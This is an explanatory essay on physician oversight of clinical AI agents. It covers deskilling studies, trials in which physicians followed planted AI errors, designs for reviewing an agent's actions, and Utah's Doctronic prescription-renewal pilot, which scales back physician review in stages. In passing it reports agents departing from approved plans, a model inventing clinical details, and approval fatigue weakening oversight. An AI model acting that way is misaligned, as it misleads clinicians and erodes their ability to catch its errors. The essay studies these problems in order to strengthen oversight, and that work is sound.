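The World Medical Association holds that the physician must always have final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy. The reasoning is that someone who can bear the consequences of a decision must answer to a patient harmed by it. Software cannot lose a license or savings, so a person must make the decision.

The premises do not fully support the conclusion. A physician who signs a nurse's renewal protocol answers for prescriptions that they never see individually. A company can answer for its agent too, and Doctronic said in January that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI. In May, however, the Utah Office found a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and proposed deleting it. Mello had also objected to the company's disclaimers. The case shows that who is answerable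 depends on what the parties have agreed to, and a physician's signature on each prescription does not settle that.

Case-by-case approval can even misplace responsibility. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) point out in *First, do NOHARM* that developers expect physicians to review and take responsibility for every output, although the models cannot reliably signal when they are uncertain. A physician with seconds per case may be answerable for errors they had little chance of finding. In its statement, the World Medical Association also asks for liability in proportion to each party's role, which is hard to reconcile with always giving the physician final responsibility.

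Patients may also want to challenge a decision. The association would give them a right to dispute AI recommendations and, where feasible, to refuse AI and ask for a human-only assessment. If the agent has applied its rules correctly but the rules do not fit the patient, asking it again will not help, and the patient needs a person with the authority to make an exception. This is a reason to keep a clinician available, but not to require one to approve undisputed cases. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, said the company has doctors available for questions from patients and pharmacists.

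A right to challenge decisions mostly protects patients from wrong refusals. A patient whose renewal the agent wrongly approved has no reason to complain, because they got what they asked for. The argument for such a right is strongest in insurance, where the disputed decision is usually a denial. The AMA opposes replacing physician review of coverage with autonomous or semiautonomous AI, and wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data and guidelines behind a denial.

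### Whether clinicians lose skills they stop using

When an agent fails or hands over a difficult case, a clinician has to do the work. Clinicians stay able to do it through practice, and they get much less practice when an agent handles the routine cases. Those who accept both premises conclude that clinicians must keep doing some of the work themselves.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Zhou (2025) reviewed the study in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and doctors then performed some examinations with it and some without. The researchers compared examinations done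 without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

There were 1,443 such examinations, 795 before and 648 after, by 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but that difference was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

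Since this was an observational comparison of two periods, something other than the software may have caused the drop. Zhou notes that the study did not make clear whether later patients were randomly assigned to examinations without AI. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but this difference should have raised the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for sex and age and still found lower odds of detection after the software arrived, but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured.

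A larger study found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimeters was 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent for the six experienced doctors, and 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent for the seven less experienced doctors. After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

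Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. Yuichi Mori co-authored both studies. The Norwegian study does not rule out a modest loss among experienced doctors, and some of the less experienced ones performed fewer than 20 examinations in the final phase.

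A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline, which the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues caution that the study lasted three years, long enough that doctors' ordinary improvement could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, who describe their work as hypothesis-generating.

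The Polish situation is more relevant to a clinic with an agent, because the clinic's physicians would use the agent on most days and take over when it failed. It is unclear whether the result applies to prescribing, because deciding whether to renew a prescription means reading a chart and questioning a patient, which has little in common with spotting a growth on video.

Even if the loss of skill is real, approving an agent's finished work is a poor way to prevent it, since a physician who clicks "approve" does not practice making the decision. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and measure performance with and without AI separately. A renewal clinic could follow this advice by having physicians decide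 a share of requests from scratch before seeing the agent's answer.

### Harm from delay and shortage

One argument against requiring a clinician to approve every action is that clinicians are scarce, so some patients wait longer, and waiting can harm them too. Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's commerce department, hopes that AI can increase access and reduce costs in low-risk interactions. Pavelle said that Doctronic's process almost always takes less than 30 minutes from the first message to a prescription waiting at the pharmacy. New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for a conventional appointment, according to the state's memorandum. The memorandum also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed.

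Only some of those deaths could be related to renewals. Patients also stop taking medicines because of cost, side effects, complicated regimens or a poor understanding of the treatment, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's summary of a paper about the pilot in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Automatic renewal solves none of these problems. Sara Gerke, a law professor who wrote the paper with Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen, accepts that automatic renewal may help some patients, but thinks clinicians need to be in the loop because people's health changes all the time.

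Wu and colleagues measured the danger of inaction more directly, using 100 cases based on real requests from primary care doctors for a specialist's advice. Doing nothing had the potential to cause severe harm in 37 percent of the cases, compared with 2.9 to 24.6 percent for the AI models. The doctors had already decided to seek help with these patients, so inaction is probably less dangerous in an ordinary renewal.

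A clinic can also shorten the wait while keeping physician review. It could let the agent release a 30-day supply immediately and have a physician examine the case before the next one, much as Utah's pharmacists supply a patient until the prescriber is available. This would suit lisinopril better than a drug that could cause serious harm within the month.

### Whether a clinician improves the result

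The demand for clinician approval usually rests on the belief that a clinician with AI does better than AI alone. BMJ Future Health uses the term "fundamental theorem of informatics" for a version of this belief, that a human and a computer together outperform either one alone. The physician Robert Wachter has argued in a book that physicians aided by AI will provide the highest tier of care and that AI alone will be the "economy class".

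Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla disagreed in an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Their main premises are that AI already surpasses physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, selecting tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases, and that once AI is consistently better alone, people who correct it tend to make the results worse. They conclude that AI alone will probably provide the best care for some cognitive tasks, and expect it to be ready for some workflows by 2030.

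For the second premise, they cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Combining humans and AI improved results where humans alone had outperformed AI, and worsened them where AI alone had done better. One likely reason is that people, especially experts, override algorithmic advice even after learning it is more accurate.

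Physician review can increase the total number of errors. Suppose an agent decides 1,000 renewal requests and gets 20 wrong. A physician who catches half of those errors removes ten, but if the same physician also wrongly reverses 2 percent of the 980 correct decisions, that adds about 20, for a total of about 30. Review lowers the total only if the physician reverses fewer than about 1 percent of correct decisions. If the agent makes only five errors in 1,000 and the physician still catches half, that limit falls to about a quarter of 1 percent. But this count weights all errors equally. Most of the physician's mistakes would be unnecessary refusals, which patients notice and can challenge, while the errors caught might include a dangerous renewal.

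The medical trials do not show that a human always improves the result. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. AI helped more in a later trial of 92 physicians planning treatment, described in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. It raised their scores by 6.5 points, and they spent about two minutes longer on each case.

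Both trials used a model that is long outdated, but Wu and colleagues found a similar gap with GPT-5.4 in 2026. They had 101 American physicians write management plans, with and without AI. Access to AI improved the plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. Many left out good recommendations that the AI had given them, although the physicians also contributed good ones that it had missed. The researchers calculated that if the physicians had added all of the AI's suggestions to their own plans, they would have outscored both their actual answers and the AI as they had used it.

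In *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026), AI raised the average diagnostic accuracy of 81 orthopedic physicians from between 52.5 and 60.9 percent, depending on experience, to between 65.0 and 68.0 percent. This shows that AI helped the physicians, but not whether the physicians improved on AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with AI and found that they did not always outperform AI alone, but rated the evidence as highly uncertain.

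In tests based on written cases, physicians and AI usually work from the same text, so the physicians cannot use what they learned about a patient at earlier visits, which Whyte and Desai consider their most valuable contribution. The results therefore apply fairly well to a physician approving items from a queue, but poorly to one who knows the patient.

High scores on written cases may also not lead to better health for patients. Sumant Ranji, a physician who worked on the study by Wu and colleagues, draws on medicine's long experience with quality improvement in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* to urge caution about the *JAMA* essay. A Kenyan trial supports that caution. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on 9,691 patients at 16 facilities, where clinical officers were randomly assigned to work with or without AI assistance. Treatment failed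 within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other, with no significant difference after adjustment. The trial found no sign of harm from the AI. It had no group treated by AI alone, so it did not measure what the officers themselves added.

Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds that the essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is fair, but it adds no new evidence from real care.

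In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), Whyte responded by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. A routine prescription renewal is a much easier case for AI. The pharmacy editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* offers a better reply, arguing that researchers have evaluated medical agents in only a limited range of structured, well-resourced settings, and that the results may justify supervised use but not autonomous prescribing.

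The case for supervision needs evidence too. To test whether approval helps, researchers could randomly assign renewal requests to an agent acting alone or to an agent that needs a physician's approval, then count dangerous renewals, unnecessary refusals and days patients went without medicine in each group. None of these studies made that comparison.

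## How clinicians review an agent's work, and how many errors they catch

A physician who reviews an agent's work can protect the patient only if they notice an error and act on it in time. How likely that is depends on what the physician sees, how long they have to review it, and whether the agent's action has already taken effect. Clinics can set up the review in several ways.

### Five review designs

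Approving each action separately gives the physician the most control. The screen shows one proposed step, such as a prescription or a reply to a patient. Reading a prescription can take seconds, but reviewing a drafted note or message takes longer. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies and had to edit nearly all the ones they used. Many felt less burdened, but the drafts did not consistently save them time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) attributes the extra editing to errors and unnecessary details in the drafts.

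Requiring a physician to approve each step works badly when a task has many steps, because every request interrupts the physician and shows only a fragment of the case. The telehealth company Alan used a similar design for its chat agent, Mo. A general practitioner had to rate every reply within 15 minutes and could edit replies or take over the conversation. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, point out that the number of available clinicians limits how far such supervision can expand.

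A clinic can instead have the agent bundle its steps into a plan that the physician approves once. For the lisinopril patient, the physician would see the renewal, the blood test and the appointment together, and might notice that the test falls three weeks after the tablets run out, which would be easy to miss when approving each step separately. But one click then covers several decisions, and a wrong tablet quantity is easier to miss between two sensible bookings. The agent may also depart from the plan when a tool call fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on programmers who assumed an agent would follow its plan. The software could require new approval whenever an action differs from the approved plan.

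A physician who reviews an agent's work after the fact can see how the case turned out, including whether the pharmacy accepted the prescription and whether the patient called back. This makes some errors easier to spot than they were beforehand. But nobody is waiting for the review, so it is easy to postpone. Poursoltan and colleagues include time to correction among the measures a health system should collect.

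Clinicians can estimate the error rate with modest effort by reviewing a random sample. If a physician reads 300 randomly chosen renewals and finds no errors, the clinic can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent, provided the physician would have recognized an error. At two minutes per case, that takes ten hours. Sampling is much worse at finding rare, dangerous errors. If five of 10,000 renewals are dangerous, a physician who reads a random 1,000 has a 59 percent chance of seeing none of the five.

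When a rule sends a case to a reviewer, the reviewer should see the reason for the referral as well as the case. In *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026) propose such rules for primary care. Advanced practice nurses, such as nurse practitioners, would check AI-drafted messages and notes first. They would pass a message to a physician if it implied a new diagnosis or treatment, or if it concerned medicines beyond refills. In triage, repeated contacts or any warning sign would also trigger a referral. Software could never place an order or send a prescription by itself, so these rules would forbid an autonomous lisinopril renewal.

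Miura and colleagues call the work of checking fluent drafts a "verification tax". They want clinics to reserve time for it, because otherwise the burden moves from physicians to nurses. Their article is a commentary, and they have not tested this proposal.

Rules can also depend on the software's own uncertainty. When ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, detects that it cannot answer a question, it sends the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. If it gives a confident wrong answer instead, the nurse-midwives never see the question.

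### Google's test of delayed approval

Vedadi and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested a bundled design, in which a physician reviews all of the agent's work together after the patient interview. Their system, guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, interviews the patient by text but is not allowed to give an individual diagnosis or treatment advice. One component asks the questions, and a second checks each of the system's replies for medical advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the interview, a third component writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees the transcript, note and draft on one screen and can edit the note and the draft, then either release the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

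Actors played the patient in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview, and 19 other physicians rated the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
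|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message accepted by the reviewer, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Favorable rating of the overall result | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because the clinicians had no training in this unusual task and physicians in particular are used to discussing a diagnosis as they take a history. Vedadi and colleagues caution against using the results to judge how the professions perform in ordinary practice.

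The reviewing physicians thought that about 40 percent of the sections they read needed clinically significant edits. Yet their edits to g-AMIE's work improved the quality of the diagnosis in only four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Edits to the early-career physicians' work improved the diagnosis in 12 scenarios, and edits to the work of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants improved it in ten. The independent raters also judged that reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3 percent of cases.

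This is close to a direct comparison of an agent's proposals with and without physician review, and the review did slightly more harm than good for diagnosis. However, it improved recommendations for follow-up, and the reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented. When a draft is already good, edits have more room to worsen it than to improve it. Some of the apparent harm may also come from disagreement between two groups of physicians about what a note is for, since reviewers sometimes edited for billing or readability.

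The screen may have limited the reviewers, who said in interviews that it gave them too few ways to contact the patient or move the case to more urgent care. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40 percent less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That is a worthwhile saving, but the review still took about 60 percent as long as a consultation.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. It used actors, text-only consultations and an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers did not plant errors in the notes, so the study does not measure what share of errors reviewers catch.

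### When the AI is wrong

Researchers have to know where the errors are to measure how many clinicians miss. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. About 70 percent consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

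Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those who received the faulty set. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 percent. Since these averages include three cases in which both groups received sound recommendations, the effect in the faulty cases was presumably about twice as large. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone. It also had no untrained group, so it can't rule out that the course helped somewhat.

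*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides counts that come closer to a catch rate. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer, with cited sources, from an AI system called CORA. Their average accuracy was 70.8 percent alone and 82.6 percent after seeing CORA's answers.

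Based on the counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of these, the physician started with the correct answer and kept it 31 times. In the other 44, the physician started with a wrong answer and never reached the correct one. Physicians therefore ended with the correct answer in about a third of these 92 decisions. The catch rate could be higher when a physician is approving an agent's work, because noticing that something is wrong is easier than finding the right answer.

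When physicians thought that a cited source supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so those already persuaded by the answer may have been readier to see support for it.

Specialists seem to have been harder to mislead in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment. They estimated tumor cell percentages, and the researchers checked whether an estimate crossed a 25 percent threshold after the AI gave its own. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the specialists' estimates crossed the threshold 67 times. These changes corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one 38 times. The harmful changes made up about 7 percent of the 560 assessments, but this is not a miss rate because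 the total includes assessments where the AI's advice was correct.

Reviewers also tend to accept an error when correcting it takes effort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labeling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so required extra work, or if they had a more favorable attitude toward AI. Many approval screens also make rejecting a prescription more work than accepting it, because accepting takes one click, while rejecting means typing a reason and phoning the patient.

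Human review can work very well under other conditions. *For the record* cites evidence that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. One likely reason is that a misheard word often looks odd on the page, and the person who dictated the note knows what it should say. *For the record* warns that omissions are harder to notice, because the reader has to think of what is missing. A potassium result that an agent failed to find is one such omission.

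### Replacing a second reading of mammograms

Breast cancer screening is a good example of AI safely replacing some human checking. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

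Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard double reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who received a negative result, was 98.5 percent in both groups. Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the double-reading group. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's criterion for being no worse than double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44.2 percent reduction in reading workload. It also describes ScreenTrustCAD, a separate study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists without reducing the number of cancers found.

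In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist still read each mammogram. The result therefore supports dropping a second human reading in selected cases, but not letting an agent send prescriptions without any human review.

Reading an image also differs from reviewing a chain of actions. The radiologist sees the same image as the software and answers one question about it, while a physician reviewing a renewal usually sees only what the agent retrieved. A suspicious mammogram leads to more tests before anyone treats the patient, but a renewal gives the patient a drug. Researchers can count the cancers that screening missed, because those cancers eventually appear. But if a patient reaches an emergency room with high potassium, perhaps nobody will connect it to a renewal three weeks earlier.

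The Swedish study also had a large sample, about 100,000 repetitions of nearly the same task. An agent may take a different route through each chart, so 100,000 renewals would give less information about any particular route.

### Reviewing 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 2 percent of them, or 200, are wrong. A physician who catches 60 percent of the errors stops 120 and lets 80 through. The 60 percent is an assumption, and the experiments with CORA and ChatGPT suggest it may be too high for subtle errors.

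Reading all 10,000 actions takes about 56 hours at 20 seconds each, or 333 hours at two minutes each. Few people could stay equally attentive throughout. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions about fatigue and volume.

| Situation | Wrong actions | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions, steady attention | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| 10,000 actions, attention fades halfway | 200 | 60%, then 30% | 110 |
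| 30,000 actions, enough extra reviewers | 600 | 60% | 240 |
| 30,000 actions, same reviewers in a hurry | 600 | 40% | 360 |
| 10,000 actions, agent wrong 0.2% of the time, inattentive reviewer | 20 | 30% | 14 |

In the fourth row, higher volume triples the number of errors and reduces the share that reviewers catch. In the last row, the physician sees a mistake only once every 500 cases and so checks less carefully. Fewer errors reach patients than in any other row, even though the physician is much worse at finding them. A clinic would therefore gain more from improving the agent than from urging the reviewer to be more careful, although the 14 remaining errors could include a dangerous one.

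Escalation can do better than having the physician read everything, but only if the rules select most of the errors. Suppose they select 1,000 of the 10,000 actions, and the physician, with more time for each, catches 80 percent of the errors among them. To stop 120 errors, as before, the selected actions would have to include 150 of the 200 errors, or three-quarters. A random selection of 1,000 would include about 20, and the physician would catch about 16.

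### Whether agents push clinicians out of the loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents makes people worse at it. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. It also asks for approval so often that people stop paying attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Supervisors also do less of the underlying work and lose the knowledge they need to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the way agents are now built and deployed harms effective oversight, and they want developers and employers to design for human attention from the start.

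This position paper includes no experiment, and its evidence about agents comes largely from software development. The trials in Pakistan and dermatology clearly support its premise that physicians follow wrong advice. Its premise that they lose skill is less certain because the colonoscopy studies conflict.

There is even less clinical evidence about fatigue. The pathology experiment put some experts under time pressure, and they abandoned correct judgments about as often as without it, in roughly 7 percent of assessments, but their estimates were further from the truth when they did. The experiment tested the effect of hurrying, which is different from the fatigue of approving hundreds of renewals in a week. A clinic could measure fatigue by comparing the errors physicians catch early and late in a long session of approvals.

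The reviewing physicians in the Google study edited often, which contradicts the picture of an overseer who approves everything, and some of their edits made a good diagnosis worse. In the dermatology study, physicians resisted nearly all of the wrong answers that seemed to lack support. These reviewers were still exercising oversight, but they handled only a modest number of cases, under observation and without patients waiting. The argument by Mitchell and colleagues is most convincing for a busy queue where the physician has seconds per case and errors are rare, which is also where clinics have the most to gain from an agent.

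### What makes review effective

Reviewers' most obvious need is enough time, and a clinic can calculate how much before launch. If a careful check takes two minutes, one physician can review about 30 renewals an hour, so a plan that assumes 200 an hour depends on cursory checks. The pathology experiment partly tested time pressure, but none of these studies varied the time clinicians had to approve an agent's actions. The two minutes is therefore a guess that each clinic would have to replace with its own measurement.

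The evidence for a decision, such as a potassium value and its date, should appear beside the proposed action. An explanation written by the AI is a poor substitute. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. The dermatology results suggest that real sources can also mislead if they only appear to support the answer. The dermatology study had no group that saw CORA's answers without sources, so it does not show whether the sources helped overall.

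Warning physicians that a particular recommendation may be wrong seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Unlike in the earlier trial in Pakistan, all the physicians faced the errors, and only one group received help. That group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from the ratings of three other language models. The group with help scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because its physicians received both aids together, the trial cannot show which one worked. A green light on a wrong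 recommendation might also make physicians less careful, so a clinic would need to know how often wrong recommendations get a green light.

The reviewer also needs the power to stop the agent. Rejecting one prescription does little good if the agent is making the same mistake in 50 other charts. A physician who sees a repeated error should be able to suspend that type of renewal without waiting for the vendor or a committee. The doctors supervising Mo could take over a conversation, while those in the Google study wanted more options than they had. Neither example is a test of whether such powers prevent harm, and rare emergencies would be difficult to study.

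After launch, a clinic can track how often reviewers edit or reject the agent's proposals. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that few edits may mean either that the AI is accurate or that nobody is checking it properly. A high rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers can be wrong. In one study they cite, an AI extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human errors accounted for nearly half of its disagreements with human reviewers. Someone therefore has to check some of the disagreements and decide who was right.

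A clinic can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting test cases. It adds proposals it knows are wrong to the ordinary queue, and software keeps them from reaching a pharmacy. Suppose it plants 100 and the reviewers catch 60. If the same reviewers also caught 120 real errors, there were probably about 200 real errors in total, and about 80 got through. With only 100 planted cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent, so the reviewers may have missed between about 50 and 120 real errors. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so a clinic should model them on errors it has found.

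Researchers have used planted errors to measure automation bias, but the trials did not test whether planting them routinely keeps clinicians alert. The measurement also goes out of date. Miura and colleagues note that a vendor's update or a change in local templates can alter a model's behavior, and they recommend regular sampling and audits to keep the escalation thresholds right. If the rejection rate falls from 3 percent in January to 0.5 percent in June, a new set of planted errors can help the clinic tell whether the agent has improved or the reviewers have stopped reading.

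## Utah's prescription renewal pilot: reducing physician review in stages

Utah's contract with Doctronic, the company whose AI renews prescriptions there, sets out how physician review will shrink. Physicians at first approve every renewal, later check each one after it has gone out, and finally review only a small sample. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle and two state officials signed the contract on October 23 and 24, 2025, though its title is still *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

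The two officials head the Office of AI Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing. Together they can waive specific state rules for one company and one product for up to 12 months, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. Doctronic wrote the safety protocol, which is part of the contract, and any change to the protocol needs written approval from the Office's director.

The evidence in Doctronic's proposal came from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, not prescription renewals. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Pavelle and his co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, were among the study's authors. Diagnosing a new complaint has little in common with noticing that a long-standing prescription has become unsafe, so evidence about renewals had to come from the pilot itself.

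### From identity check to pharmacy

A patient creates a free account and proves their identity through an outside company, probably CLEAR or ID.me. They then photograph an old prescription label or the pill bottle. The software reads the drug, dose and instructions from the photograph and matches the name on the label to the verified identity. If it cannot do this, the patient gets an email address for technical support rather than a physician.

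Next, the software queries Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription and dispensing data. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, a provider licensed in Utah takes over the case. This protects a patient who photographs last year's 10 mg lisinopril bottle after a cardiologist has prescribed 20 mg. It may not protect a patient whose hospital told them to stop the drug, because stopping does not create a new prescription.

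The AI then takes a history in eight parts:

1. the exact drug, dose, frequency and route
2. the condition it treats
3. whether it is working
4. new side effects
5. interactions with other medicines and supplements
6. recent changes in health, including whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests
7. allergies
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition

The question about laboratory tests covers whether the patient has had them. A patient could truthfully answer yes without knowing that the last potassium result was too high.

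The AI applies clinical guidelines to the answers and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. A case goes to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines, is too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the drug. The AI may not start a drug or change a dose. Patients must see a clinician, in person or by telehealth, after a limited number of renewals, but the contract leaves that number to "the accepted standard of care" for each drug. The company also has a language model review every conversation.

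Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that patients pay $4 per renewal, which Doctronic said covered verifying their identity and retrieving their medical records. This seems to conflict with the signed protocol, under which Doctronic pays all fees for verifying users.

### Which rules the state set aside

Utah law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. The Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to take action against Doctronic for letting software authorize renewals, as long as the company follows the contract. It also agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI authorized, provided the physician did not deal directly with the patient or another provider.

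Doctronic's AI must meet a telehealth provider's obligations, with several exceptions. The state treats it as meeting the requirements for taking a patient's history and making referrals if it follows the protocol's workflow and escalation rules.

The contract also exempts Doctronic's AI from the requirement that telehealth providers in Utah create and keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The company has promised to log every decision point, so the information should exist, but the contract gives patients no right to a copy. A patient who develops a side effect might therefore be unable to show their own doctor what they told the AI or why it renewed the drug.

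The state did not waive anyone's right to sue. Privacy, disclosure and cybersecurity laws still apply, and Doctronic must cover claims against the state that arise from its work. Either the Office or Doctronic can end the arrangement at any time.

### Three phases and a changing unit

The signed protocol counts patients.

| Phase | Cases reviewed | Timing of review |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every AI renewal decision for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
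| Two | Every AI renewal decision for the next 1,000 patients | After the fact |
| Three | 5 to 10 percent of all renewals | Monthly |

In phase three, physicians would also analyze escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

By January, however, Medical Economics was describing a threshold of 250 renewal decisions in each drug class. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* largely explains the difference. The pilot was originally to advance after 250 filled prescriptions in total, but the state changed the contract to require 250 in each medication group. The Office must also approve each move to phase two. The page does not date the change, and it describes the old rule in prescriptions, although the signed protocol counted patients.

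The distinction matters because one patient may renew several drugs. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many people returning almost immediately for a second or third prescription. So 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people, and several could reflect the same mistake about one patient's health.

Counting by group is a clear improvement. The contract's original list of 192 drugs has nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health. If the groups follow those classes, moving all nine out of phase one would take 2,250 filled prescriptions. But a group can still advance mostly on its most common drugs. The cardiovascular class includes both lisinopril and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, and 250 lisinopril renewals would provide little evidence of how well the AI handles sacubitril-valsartan.

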